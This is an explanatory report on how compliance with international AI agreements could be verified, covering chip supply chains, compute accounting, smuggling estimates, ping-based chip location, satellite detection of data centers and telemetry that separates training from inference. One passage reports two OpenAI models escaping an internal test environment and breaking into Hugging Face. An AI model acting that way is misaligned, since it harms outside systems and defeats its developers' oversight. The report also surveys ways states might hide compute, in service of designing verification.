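# What can and cannot be verified about AI development

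## What is there to observe in AI development?

Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement and judging compliance from that evidence. It has a long history in arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks what states report about their nuclear activities, using tools that include satellite images and inspections, and the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance directly. No agreement yet limits how far or how fast states may develop artificial intelligence, but researchers in a small field, where most papers date from 2023 or later, have begun to work out what inspectors could look at under such an agreement. They use two terms from computer security. The *prover* is the party whose compliance is in question, which may be a company or a state, and the *verifier* is the party that checks it.

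Rivals want verification because a side that restrains itself alone can end up worse off. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that, if developed carelessly, would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. A state that takes care while its rivals do not still faces the danger from their systems, and it has also weakened its own AI industry. When US Vice President JD Vance was asked about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, because China might carry on (quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026). Verification also helps a government that complies, because without it other countries cannot tell whether that government has stopped a forbidden project or hidden it.

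In 2026 the issue moved from research papers into politics. On July 28 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of these steps limits AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, has proposed that the US government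 use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China.

### The stages and their traces

Building a model starts with hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the very narrow supply chain for AI chips, which are processors built for the large parallel calculations of AI. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all the advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Every AI chip therefore passes through a few factories, and after that it leaves records of shipments, customs entries and payments. A buyer can obscure these records with shell companies or smuggling, but nobody can duplicate the chip itself.

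The chips go into data centers, where thousands of them work together. A large data center is hard to overlook because it draws a great deal of power, turns nearly all of it into heat, and needs conspicuous cooling equipment to remove that heat. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, the draw of roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Builders can try to hide these measurable traces, called signatures. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists the obvious methods: putting the site underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water, or placing the data center inside a power plant, where a heavy electrical load would not look unusual. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines the seabed as another hiding place.

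The next stage is training, the computation that sets the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Developers first run an enormous amount of data through the model and then refine it, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and a score determines how its weights change. For the most advanced models, this occupies thousands of chips or far more, for months. An observer inside the building could see traffic between chips, a pattern of power use, logs, the code and data, and saved intermediate versions of the weights. Most of this is not visible from outside. A verifier who knows how much energy reaches the site can convert it into a rough number of FLOP (single arithmetic operations), but Wasil and colleagues warn that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. The verifier also can't tell from the total what the operations were for,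 since the same chips can serve customers, run scientific simulations or train a prohibited model.

Months of training in a data center produce a file of numbers, called weights, that fits on portable storage. Anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware. A copy works as well as the original and leaves the original in place, so the owner of a stolen model may not notice the theft. The only traces are signs of movement or access, such as a burst of network traffic or a log entry, and the operator controls the log. Once copies have spread, a verifier can no longer know where the model runs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data center and watching that data center closely.

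Developers usually test a model for dangerous abilities and bad behavior before releasing it. The developer and any outside testers it admits hold the records of these tests, which consist of questions, answers and scores. A verifier who receives a score needs to know that it belongs to the model in use and not to a milder version. Even then, the score may be less informative than the verifier would like. The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes in *Verification of Frontier AI* that many properties of the most advanced models are difficult to verify even for the people who built them.

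A model is easier to observe after release than at any earlier point, because anyone can question a public chatbot. But Baker and colleagues point out that this verifies little. A dishonest developer might recognize an inspector's questions and serve special answers. The model's behavior also does not reveal how the developer trained it. And questioning the chatbot misses everything that never reaches the public, such as a disinformation operation, a cyberattack or risky research inside the company.

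A breach in July 2026 illustrates the last problem. Two OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One was a research prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release, so a study of OpenAI's public products would not have found it. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI was slow to see what its models were doing even though it had full access to its own machines.

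| Stage | Trace | Who can see it | Can someone copy or hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture | Factory output, shipments, customs entries, payments | Chip makers and their suppliers, customs offices, banks; inspectors with access | No copying; smuggling and shell companies can hide the buyer |
| Data center | Building, cooling equipment, heat, power draw | Anyone with satellite images if the site is large; the power company; builders and staff | No copying; the owner can bury it, disguise it or split it into small sites |
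| Training run | Power pattern, traffic between chips, logs, code and data | The operator and its staff; outsiders see total power at best | The operator can falsify records, mix the run with other work or spread it over several sites |
| Weights file | The file itself; network traffic or log entries when it moves | Whoever has access to the storage | Perfect copies at almost no cost, easy to hide |
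| Testing | Questions, answers, scores | The developer and the testers it admits | The developer can withhold results or test a different model |
| Release and use | Public answers; computing work in data centers | Everyone for public products; only the operator for internal use | Internal use is invisible from outside; anyone with the weights can run further copies |

Every stage in the table leaves a trace in human memory. Engineers, builders and accountants know what they worked on, so a whistleblower or an interview could in principle provide evidence about any stage. How much this helps depends on how many people a violation requires and how loyal they are.

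The column on who can see a trace matters as much as the trace itself. In an early catalogue, Wasil and colleagues group ten verification methods by the access they need. Five need little or no consent from the suspected state: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. They call these *national technical means*, a term that in arms control usually covers a state's own satellites and remote sensors. Three more require admission to the country: inspections of data centers, of chip factories and of AI developers. The remaining two, tracking a chip's location and having it report forbidden uses automatically, require rules for the hardware and therefore the cooperation of manufacturers.

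Apart from whistleblowers, the methods that need no permission apply mainly to chips and buildings. From the training run onward, a verifier mostly needs a person on the inside or a device attached to the machines. Scher and Thiergart add that access can often stand in for missing technology. For example, without chips that can be trusted to report their own location, inspectors can count chips and install cameras. Such access is intrusive, and governments may refuse it.

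### Why compute comes first

Most proposals begin with *compute*, the amount of calculation that a party uses or has available, measured in FLOP or in chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five reasons for this. Advanced AI needs compute, in amounts that have doubled about every six months for a decade. The equipment is bulky enough to detect. Compute can be measured, and it can be withheld from someone, which is hardly possible with an idea. Its production is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, so a verification system would need the consent of relatively few parties.

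Other inputs do worse on these counts. Baker and colleagues considered accounting for electricity instead, but noted that it has so many other uses that a verifier would have to pry into much of an economy to learn about a small part of it. Algorithms and data take up so little physical space that a search for them would have to cover every drive and laptop. AI chips are specialized enough that a verifier can leave most of the economy alone, and they are used in large enough quantities to be found.

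Software is also hard to verify because it can change quickly. A programmer can change the training code in minutes, and a short round of further training can remove a model's safeguards without changing the file's size or the machines it runs on. By comparison, an inspector who counts 10,000 chips on Monday can expect to find them there on Friday, since moving them takes trucks, a new building and another 10 megawatts of power. A verified statement about software therefore holds only for one version at one moment, and the verifier must somehow link it to what the chips actually ran. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives examples of such statements, including that certain chips perform only inference (running a finished model to produce outputs), or that the model running on them has passed agreed tests. Amodo builds hardware for such checks and so has an interest in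 the matter, but the examples are fair. Each makes a claim about software checkable by tying it to a known set of machines.

Focusing on compute has drawbacks. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to large-scale activity, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months. To verify smaller-scale activity, a verifier would have to intrude on small clusters and eventually on consumer equipment, and would need much finer measurements. They concede that an advanced model may not need to run at large scale to be dangerous. Compute is also only a proxy for what governments fear. A verifier could establish beyond doubt that a model took fewer than some number of FLOP to train, and the model could still be harmful.

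### Declared and undeclared uses

Baker and colleagues start from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency and divide the verifier's work into checking that declared uses of large-scale compute comply with the rules and checking that no undeclared uses exist. To *declare* a use is to report it, preferably through technology that keeps trade secrets and state secrets confidential. The two checks cover all uses, so if both succeed, every use complies.

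A concrete case shows what each part involves. Suppose a company declares that it trained a certain model on a certain cluster of chips. It could cheat in four ways, and the framework has a check for each:

- The declaration is false, and the cluster really trained something else. The verifier must confirm that the declared work produced the declared model.
- The declaration is true, but the work breaks a rule, for instance because the training data include prohibited biological sequences. The verifier must test the declared models, data and code against the rules.
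- The same cluster also did other work that the company left out. The verifier must account for all the computing time of known machines.
- The company has another cluster that nobody knows about. The verifier must establish that no hidden data centers exist, and no large scattered collections of chips under one party's control.

A rational violator will choose the method of evasion least likely to be caught, so the chance of catching one is roughly the lowest of the four detection chances. If these are 95, 90, 80 and 30 percent, the whole system has about a 30 percent chance of catching the violator, and raising the 80 to 99 does not improve it. Baker and colleagues note an exception: a violator might hide half of a forbidden run in the unaccounted hours of a known cluster and half in a secret one, keeping each part below the size that triggers suspicion. They suggest leaving a margin, for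 example by setting the threshold for each check at half the amount that the agreement forbids.

Showing that a country has no undeclared activity is harder than checking what it has declared. A declaration gives the verifier a place, a date and a set of records to compare, and a prover who wants to pass has reason to help. A verifier searching for undeclared activity has none of these advantages. If the search finds nothing, that is what one would expect whether the country is clean or hides things well.

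Verifiers can avoid this problem by subtracting instead of searching. For known machines, researchers call this compute accounting. The verifier takes all the hours that the chips could have worked, deducts the hours it has confirmed, and checks whether the remainder would be enough for a violation. The more chips there are, the larger the share of hours the verifier must confirm. Suppose, hypothetically, that a forbidden training run needs 5,000 chips for three months. If a country has 100,000 declared chips and the verifier accounts for 99 percent of their time, the unconfirmed time equals the work of 1,000 chips, which is too little for the run. With a million declared chips, the same 99 percent leaves the work of 10,000 chips unconfirmed, twice what the run needs.

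*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes one way to reduce what remains unverified. The verifier records timestamped digital fingerprints of all traffic across the link between a data center and the outside world. The prover must later show that the declared work accounts for that traffic. The link is a promising place to monitor because the machines' inputs and results must cross it, whatever work they do. However, the verifier must first know that the data center exists.

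Accounting for hidden data centers has to start at the chip factory. Scher and Thiergart advise tracking chips and their supply chain rather than trying to detect secret buildings, partly because many separate sites can increasingly train a model together. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip goes from the factory into a monitored site, the search for hidden capacity is necessary only once, for the chips that already exist when the agreement begins. They also find that this search is the first part of verification to fail as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. Small sites are hard to find because they look like ordinary buildings, of which there are very many.

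Their comparison may slightly overstate how easy known sites are to verify. It assumes that inspectors have continuing physical access to the chips and can shut a facility down as a last resort. Scher and Thiergart are less confident. They judge it difficult to verify that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, partly because repeating some of the work as a check requires computers that both sides trust. Still, a verifier with doubts about a known data center can ask for more access or a shutdown, which it cannot do for a data center it doesn't know about.

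## Can a country's AI chips be counted and hidden data centers found?

A verifier can look for hidden data centers by calculating how many AI chips a country should have and checking whether inspectors find fewer, or by searching for buildings that could house and power the missing chips. Researchers and export-control officials already do both, and their results show roughly how large the errors are.

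### The chip balance

Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium with a balance sheet, and the same arithmetic works for chips. The verifier starts with the number of chips in the country when the agreement begins, adds those the country makes and imports, and subtracts those it exports, loses or retires. Inspectors then count the chips at the declared sites. If they find far fewer than the calculated total, the country has to explain where the rest went.

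A balance of this kind exists for one company, the Singapore cloud provider Megaspeed. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's catalog of Megaspeed's sites listed the equivalent of about 86,000. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI hardware, quotes these figures from press reports. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but the gap does not prove it, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

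Chips also differ in computing power, so researchers usually convert them to H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this means dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000 chips smuggled into China comes to 663,000 H100-equivalents, because many of the chips were from a newer, faster generation. An inspector therefore has to record which chips are in the racks as well as how many.

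Every term in the balance is an estimate, and the errors accumulate. The numbers below are hypothetical. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value.

| Term | Estimate | Standard error | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 600,000 | 30,000 | Past sales, declarations, counts at sites |
| Production | + 250,000 | 35,000 | Wafers, memory, packaging |
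| Imports | + 200,000 | 15,000 | Makers' shipping records, customs |
| Exports, losses and retirements | − 50,000 | 10,000 | Customs, scrapping records |
| Expected stock | 1,000,000 | about 50,000 | |

If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, so the verifier squares them, adds the squares and takes the square root. The combined standard error here is about 50,000 chips, or 5 percent of the million. The true number lies within about two standard errors of the estimate 95 percent of the time, so the range is roughly 900,000 to 1.1 million.

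Suppose the country hides 100,000 chips, the number that Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives for the leading data centers of mid-2024. Inspectors count the declared chips perfectly and raise an alarm if the count is at least 100,000 below the estimate. Half the time, the estimate will be too low, so the gap will be under 100,000 and they will raise no alarm. If the country hides 200,000 chips, the chance of an alarm rises to about 98 percent. A lower threshold would catch more cheating but also lead to more false accusations.

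The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that errors in the opening stock and new production partly cancel. If the verifier misjudges how many working chips a factory gets from its silicon, both figures will be too high or both too low, and the errors will add up. In the example, this would widen the 95 percent range to about plus or minus 130,000. A cheating state would also exploit whichever term the inspectors know least about, and no formula for random errors accounts for that.

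### How good the records are

Production is easiest to check if the verifier can compare several records from inside the industry. A chip factory prints many processors on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Its output is the number of wafers it starts, times the number of processors on each, times the yield (the share that work). Factories keep their yields confidential, and yields change with experience. If a factory starts 10,000 wafers with 60 large processors on each, it makes 300,000 working processors at a yield of 50 percent and 420,000 at 70 percent.

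High-bandwidth memory and packaging provide two more ways to count chips, since every finished AI chip needs both. A country cannot make more chips than the scarcest of its wafers, memory and packaging allows. If it has wafers for 400,000 chips but memory for only 250,000, it has either made at most 250,000 or obtained more memory from a secret source.

In China, the scarce input for AI chips is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. Even if Huawei then smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. That may reassure someone worried about the commercial race, but it is less reassuring for a chip inspector, because 11 percent of Nvidia's output would still be a very large number of chips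 to miss.

A factory's records can also misidentify the customer even when they count the chips correctly. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC. Detecting such a scheme requires finding out who is behind the orders, because counting wafers would only confirm that TSMC made the chips.

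Sales records cover most of the world's AI chips but contain ordinary mistakes. Epoch AI compiles its public estimates from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. In April 2026 it discovered that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from a category for other owners, which had inflated its world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or about 5 percent. This accidental error was as large, in relative terms, as the one in the example above.

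The product codes in customs data are too broad to separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs, as World Trade Atlas notes. Customs records are more useful when two countries have recorded the same trade. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so the buyers had less reason than the shippers to disguise them. Epoch AI says only that the gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. That caution seems right, since two countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons unrelated to smuggling.

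Chip losses and retirements get little attention in this literature, but they offer an obvious way to cheat. A company can report that 5,000 chips have burned out and move them to another building. Inspectors could prevent this by accepting a chip as retired only after they have seen it destroyed.

### Smuggled chips and China's total

The number of smuggled chips is the least certain part of a count of China's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached the country in violation of US export controls by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It looked at both diversion from the legal supply chain and sales in China, since nearly every smuggled chip has to go through both.

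On the supply side, Epoch AI added up the smuggled chips alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted that total for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median estimate of about 530,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the scaling. Epoch AI's central assumption, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators have found a quarter of the diverted chips, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. If investigators had confirmed 150,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10 percent and fewer than 190,000 at 80 percent.

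On the demand side, Epoch AI multiplied an estimated number of dealers in China by the chips each might sell, to get about 700,000. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, had earlier searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' stated stocks implied around 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. CNAS estimated a total of 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, later estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents.

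The three estimates overlap substantially, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about dealers largely from CNAS. Epoch AI also says that averaging its two approaches narrowed the final range, so part of the apparent precision comes from the averaging. These problems don't make 660,000 a bad guess, but a government could not base an accusation on it.

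By these estimates, China's real stock is also far from the simple example of one million chips. Epoch AI says that the 300,000 H100-equivalents in known smuggling allegations equal about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself, which puts the legal stock at roughly 1.2 million. Adding the range for smuggling gives a total of 1.5 to 2.8 million, and that range assumes the legal figure is exactly right. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, described smuggling routes that were still active through universities and through Southeast Asian ports.

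Outsiders made these estimates without China's help, and an agreement could greatly improve on them. Chip makers could register each new chip by serial number, and inspectors could check it on arrival. Chips sold before the agreement, whose number is uncertain, would then make up a shrinking share of the total. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, the older chips' share of all compute would fall to about 40 percent after one year and 16 percent after two. But an agreement that limited chip production would also slow this decline, and hidden chips would remain usable no matter how many registered chips were added.

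### Checking where a chip is

A registry records where a chip should be. A verifier can check that the chip is still there, without sending an inspector, by timing a signal. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a message, or ping, and measures how long the chip takes to reply with a code that only it should be able to produce. A signal travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometers away, since the signal has to go there and back.

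Suppose a company says its chips are in Tokyo. Shanghai is about 1,750 kilometers away, so a signal sent over fiber from a landmark server in Tokyo to Shanghai and back would take more than 17 milliseconds. If a chip answers faster than that, it isn't in Shanghai. The operator can make a chip look farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make it look closer than it is. For this reason, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, preferred this method to satellite positioning such as GPS, which is more precise but easier to fake.

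Delay-based location has achieved median errors below 100 kilometers in tests. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, and quotes a former Intel engineer who thinks Nvidia could add the function by updating the chips' built-in software. Real cables take detours and networks get congested, so a chip far from any landmark may respond too slowly to confirm its location, even if its owner reported it truthfully. The method also works poorly for distinguishing nearby places on opposite sides of a border, such as Hong Kong and Shenzhen.

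The most thorough recent assessment is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University published in September 2026. They compared the available methods for verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Pings and physical inspections did best, ahead of inventory software, video inspections and having customers mail chips in. They recommend a central ping system, with inspectors following up its leads. To avoid conflicts of interest, they want a certified third party to run the servers. In a companion analysis, CSET found pings more cost-effective than inspections. They expect modest benefits from the system, which would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, and they think the debate has paid too little attention to the system's shortcomings.

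The ping shows that something holding the right secret key is near the landmark, but not necessarily the chip itself. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. A smuggler could then leave a small device in Tokyo to answer the pings while the chip worked in China. They propose identifying each chip by tiny physical quirks in its hardware, and in small tests they re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that pings also show little while a chip is in transit or storage. A smuggler can exploit that period.

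Chip makers have begun to use the technique. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers confirm the identity and location of their chips for US export-control audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the tool combines data from the servers with the delay of their signals. Nvidia says the tool covers over 100,000 data-center GPUs so far. By Epoch AI's figures, the world had some 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the tool covers on the order of one percent of the total.

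An arms-control verifier would face a harder problem than an export-control office. The US government wants to know whether a chip has left a permitted country, so an error of 100 kilometers is usually acceptable. Under an agreement, a state might move chips from a declared data center to a secret one across town, and a distant landmark would not detect the move. The verifier would need a landmark at the site itself, or the counts and cameras that Scher and Thiergart propose. It would also need Huawei's cooperation, since a tool from Nvidia would not work on Chinese chips.

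### Finding data centers from above

If the balance suggests that chips are missing, the verifier has to look for them, probably starting with satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) describes the features analysts use to identify a data center. The main hall is a very large building, often with a pale, flat roof. Near it are substations, which appear as gray lots full of transformers and steel frames, and rows of backup generators. The cooling equipment is the most telling. Cooling towers have fans several feet across, which an analyst can recognize and count in images with a resolution of about 50 centimeters. A building of the same size with only truck bays around it is probably a warehouse.

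Analysts can estimate the number of chips in a data center from its cooling equipment, as Epoch AI does for its survey of AI data centers. Epoch's analysts count and measure the coolers in images and calculate how much heat they can remove, which roughly equals the site's total power. They divide that by about 1.3 to exclude the power used by cooling and other equipment, then estimate how many chips the rest could run. Every step involves assumptions. For instance, an image does not show how fast a fan turns, and analysts often have to infer the type of chip from news reports.

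For Colossus, an xAI data center in Memphis, this method gives a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts. The site's published capacity is 300 megawatts. TechSpot reports that such estimates can be off by a factor of two. When Epoch AI launched the survey, it wrote that it could estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins", which seems overstated given how wide this range is. Still, an estimate within a factor of two is enough to distinguish a 300-megawatt site from a 30-megawatt one.

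Power equipment offers a cross-check. The Memphis utility had published the capacity of two substations at Colossus, and the images showed a third of similar size. The federation's analyst used its size to estimate its capacity at about 150 megawatts, which matched what the utility had announced. Aerial photographs from April 2025 also showed a violation at the site, where there were 35 gas turbines although xAI had been eligible for permits for only 15. After complaints the company began removing some, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

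Images can also be used to check a company's announcements. In April 2025, the builder of a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. Images from that month show unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only in August.

In all these cases the analysts already knew where to look. According to the federation's study, ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because even very large ones can look too generic. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's survey and argues for wider use of satellite images, so she has no obvious reason to understate what they can do. Epoch AI's researchers find many of their sites through building permits and other local records, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes. They find others by accident, as when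 they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for a Meta data center in Ohio.

When Epoch AI's survey launched in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI compute. By early December 2026 it had reached 46 percent, with a 90 percent range from 30 to 79. The range is wide partly because the percentage depends on two uncertain numbers, the chips at the known sites and the chips sold worldwide. The survey lists 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. Most of the missing compute is presumably at sites Epoch AI has not yet surveyed rather than at secret ones. Even so, the best public survey has not located about half of the world's AI compute, and most of the sites it lists are in a country that publishes building permits.

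Chinese data centers are harder to count. Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat figures for known Chinese clusters as lower bounds because so little information is available. But Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows one campus in Inner Mongolia building by building. Colored smears on the cooling fans in satellite images showed that Building 1 was running in June 2025. Satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, so a turning fan blurs between them. Nine months later, water vapor above the cooling towers suggested that the building was still running. The analysts left out one zone of the campus because it lacked the cooling that AI chips need.

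Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, but the estimate relies on assumptions as well as observation. For example, to project the capacity of a building still under construction, it multiplied a reported maximum of 100,000 chips by 76 percent, the reported occupancy of racks in the area. An inspector in the hall could count the chips instead. Huawei also had not tried to hide the campus, where construction began with an official ceremony.

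Heat sensors help show whether a site is operating. The British company SatVu sells thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 meters. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* says that these images can reveal when cooling systems start up, sometimes weeks before a public announcement. SatVu is advertising its product, but the physics is sound. Thermal imaging also works at night, unlike ordinary photography. According to DataCentreNews UK, the same technique works on cryptocurrency mines, so a hot roof alone does not identify an AI data center.

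### Which sites escape

The size at which a data center can be detected depends on who is looking and what they know. Koopmanschap and Barten put the threshold at about 10 megawatts, which may be too low. The federation's study deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts and warns that smaller ones may show none of the usual signs.

Smuggled American chips are also easier to hide than Chinese ones, because they need less power for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus, at 1.1 million H100-equivalents on 946 megawatts of computing equipment, or nearly 1,200 per megawatt. Huawei's campus at Horinger has fewer than 500 per megawatt. To run 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents, a state would therefore need about 85 megawatts with chips like those in Colossus 2, and about 210 megawatts with Huawei's. If satellites could find every site above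 10 megawatts, the state would have to divide the Colossus 2 chips among nine sites and the Huawei chips among 21. If the real threshold is 50 megawatts, it would need only two sites for the Colossus 2 chips and five for Huawei's. Each new generation of chips that does more work per watt makes hiding easier. Whether small sites could train a model together depends on the links between them.

An underground data center still has to get rid of its heat, and its excavation takes months and is visible from above. The federation's study finds that ordinary images are much better for tracking construction than for monitoring a finished site, so a state that fears an agreement might dig before inspectors start watching. The best evidence would then be old images of the excavation, if anyone had taken them.

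Converting an existing factory avoids most of the construction. Colossus, for example, occupies a former appliance factory. An old smelter or paper mill may already have a substation, heavy power lines and cooling water. New generators or rows of fans could still reveal the conversion, but many can go indoors. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, and in hot, dry countries substations often are too. A data center tends to draw power steadily day and night, while a factory's use may follow its shifts. The power company's records would therefore probably be more useful than satellite images in such a case, although in many countries the state controls the power company.

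Finding a data center does not reveal who uses it or for what. Outsiders know that the largest site in Epoch AI's survey, in New Carlisle, Indiana, belongs to Amazon and that its chips serve Anthropic because the companies have said so. Chinese companies can legally rent many kinds of chips in other countries, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves these out because they never enter China. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving an American company's regional customers or a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. Satellite images and pings could not distinguish the two uses, so an inspector would need the rental contracts, payment records or access to the machines.

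## Can an inspector tell training from other computing?

Once inspectors have found a data center and counted its chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. Several proposed agreements would restrict the training of large new models while letting companies keep serving existing ones. Training and serving leave different physical traces because training changes a model's weights, while serving only reads them.

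In each training step, the chips run a batch of data through the model (the forward pass), calculate how each weight should change to improve the result (the backward pass), and update the weights. Inference needs only forward passes. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) points out that the backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass, so training on a text uses about three times as much energy as running only the forward pass on it.

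Large training runs also use many copies of the model at once. Each copy processes different data and computes its own corrections to the weights, and the copies have to combine these corrections regularly or they would gradually become different models. Copies that answer customers' questions don't need to communicate with each other.

### What network traffic shows

Training a model moves far more data in and out of a group of chips than serving it to customers does. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, calculate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, a full set of corrections comes to about 1.3 terabytes. If a group of chips sends one set and receives another every ten seconds, it moves about 270 gigabytes per second. A group of 72 chips serving the same model might produce 10,000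 tokens (word fragments) per chip per second, which at two bytes each is 1.4 megabytes per second, so the training traffic is nearly 200,000 times larger.

Their measurements on two small servers with four chips in total gave a similar ratio. Training sent about 1 gigabyte per second between the servers, and inference about 10 kilobytes. Generating images peaked at 700 kilobytes per second, still far below training. They also tried a training method that needs only about a hundredth of the usual traffic, and its bursts still stood out clearly.

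A verifier could use this difference by capping the traffic instead of just measuring it. Scher and Thiergart, who consider such caps especially promising, give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and an outside link that is fast enough for text but much too slow for training updates. In the experiment, a cap of 1 megabyte per second would have kept the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. Loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeds such a cap, so the rules would need an exception for it. The inspector never has to see any content, which should make the method easier for companies to accept.

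However, a cap does not prevent training that fits inside one group of chips. The prototype also ran as software on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin concede that the operator could easily falsify its readings. Rival states would need a limiter built into hardware that the verifier can trust.

### What power and memory show

An inspector can also recognize training by its power draw. In a large run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then wait while they exchange corrections to the model. Their power draw drops by about 30 percent during each exchange, roughly once a second. Inference usually lacks this regular pattern because customers' requests arrive at irregular times.

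Nvidia's chips already report their power draw, temperature and memory use, among other things, and Rahman and Tajdari tested whether these readings are enough to recognize training. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and used them to build a classifier, a program that sorts recordings into categories. It distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy, but misclassified about 3 percent of the recordings of other work as training. A chip that serves customers all day would produce 2,880 recordings of 30 seconds each, and at that error rate almost 90 of them would be labeled as training. These mistakes would probably cluster in a few unusual jobs, but a single positive result can still justify only a closer look, not an accusation.

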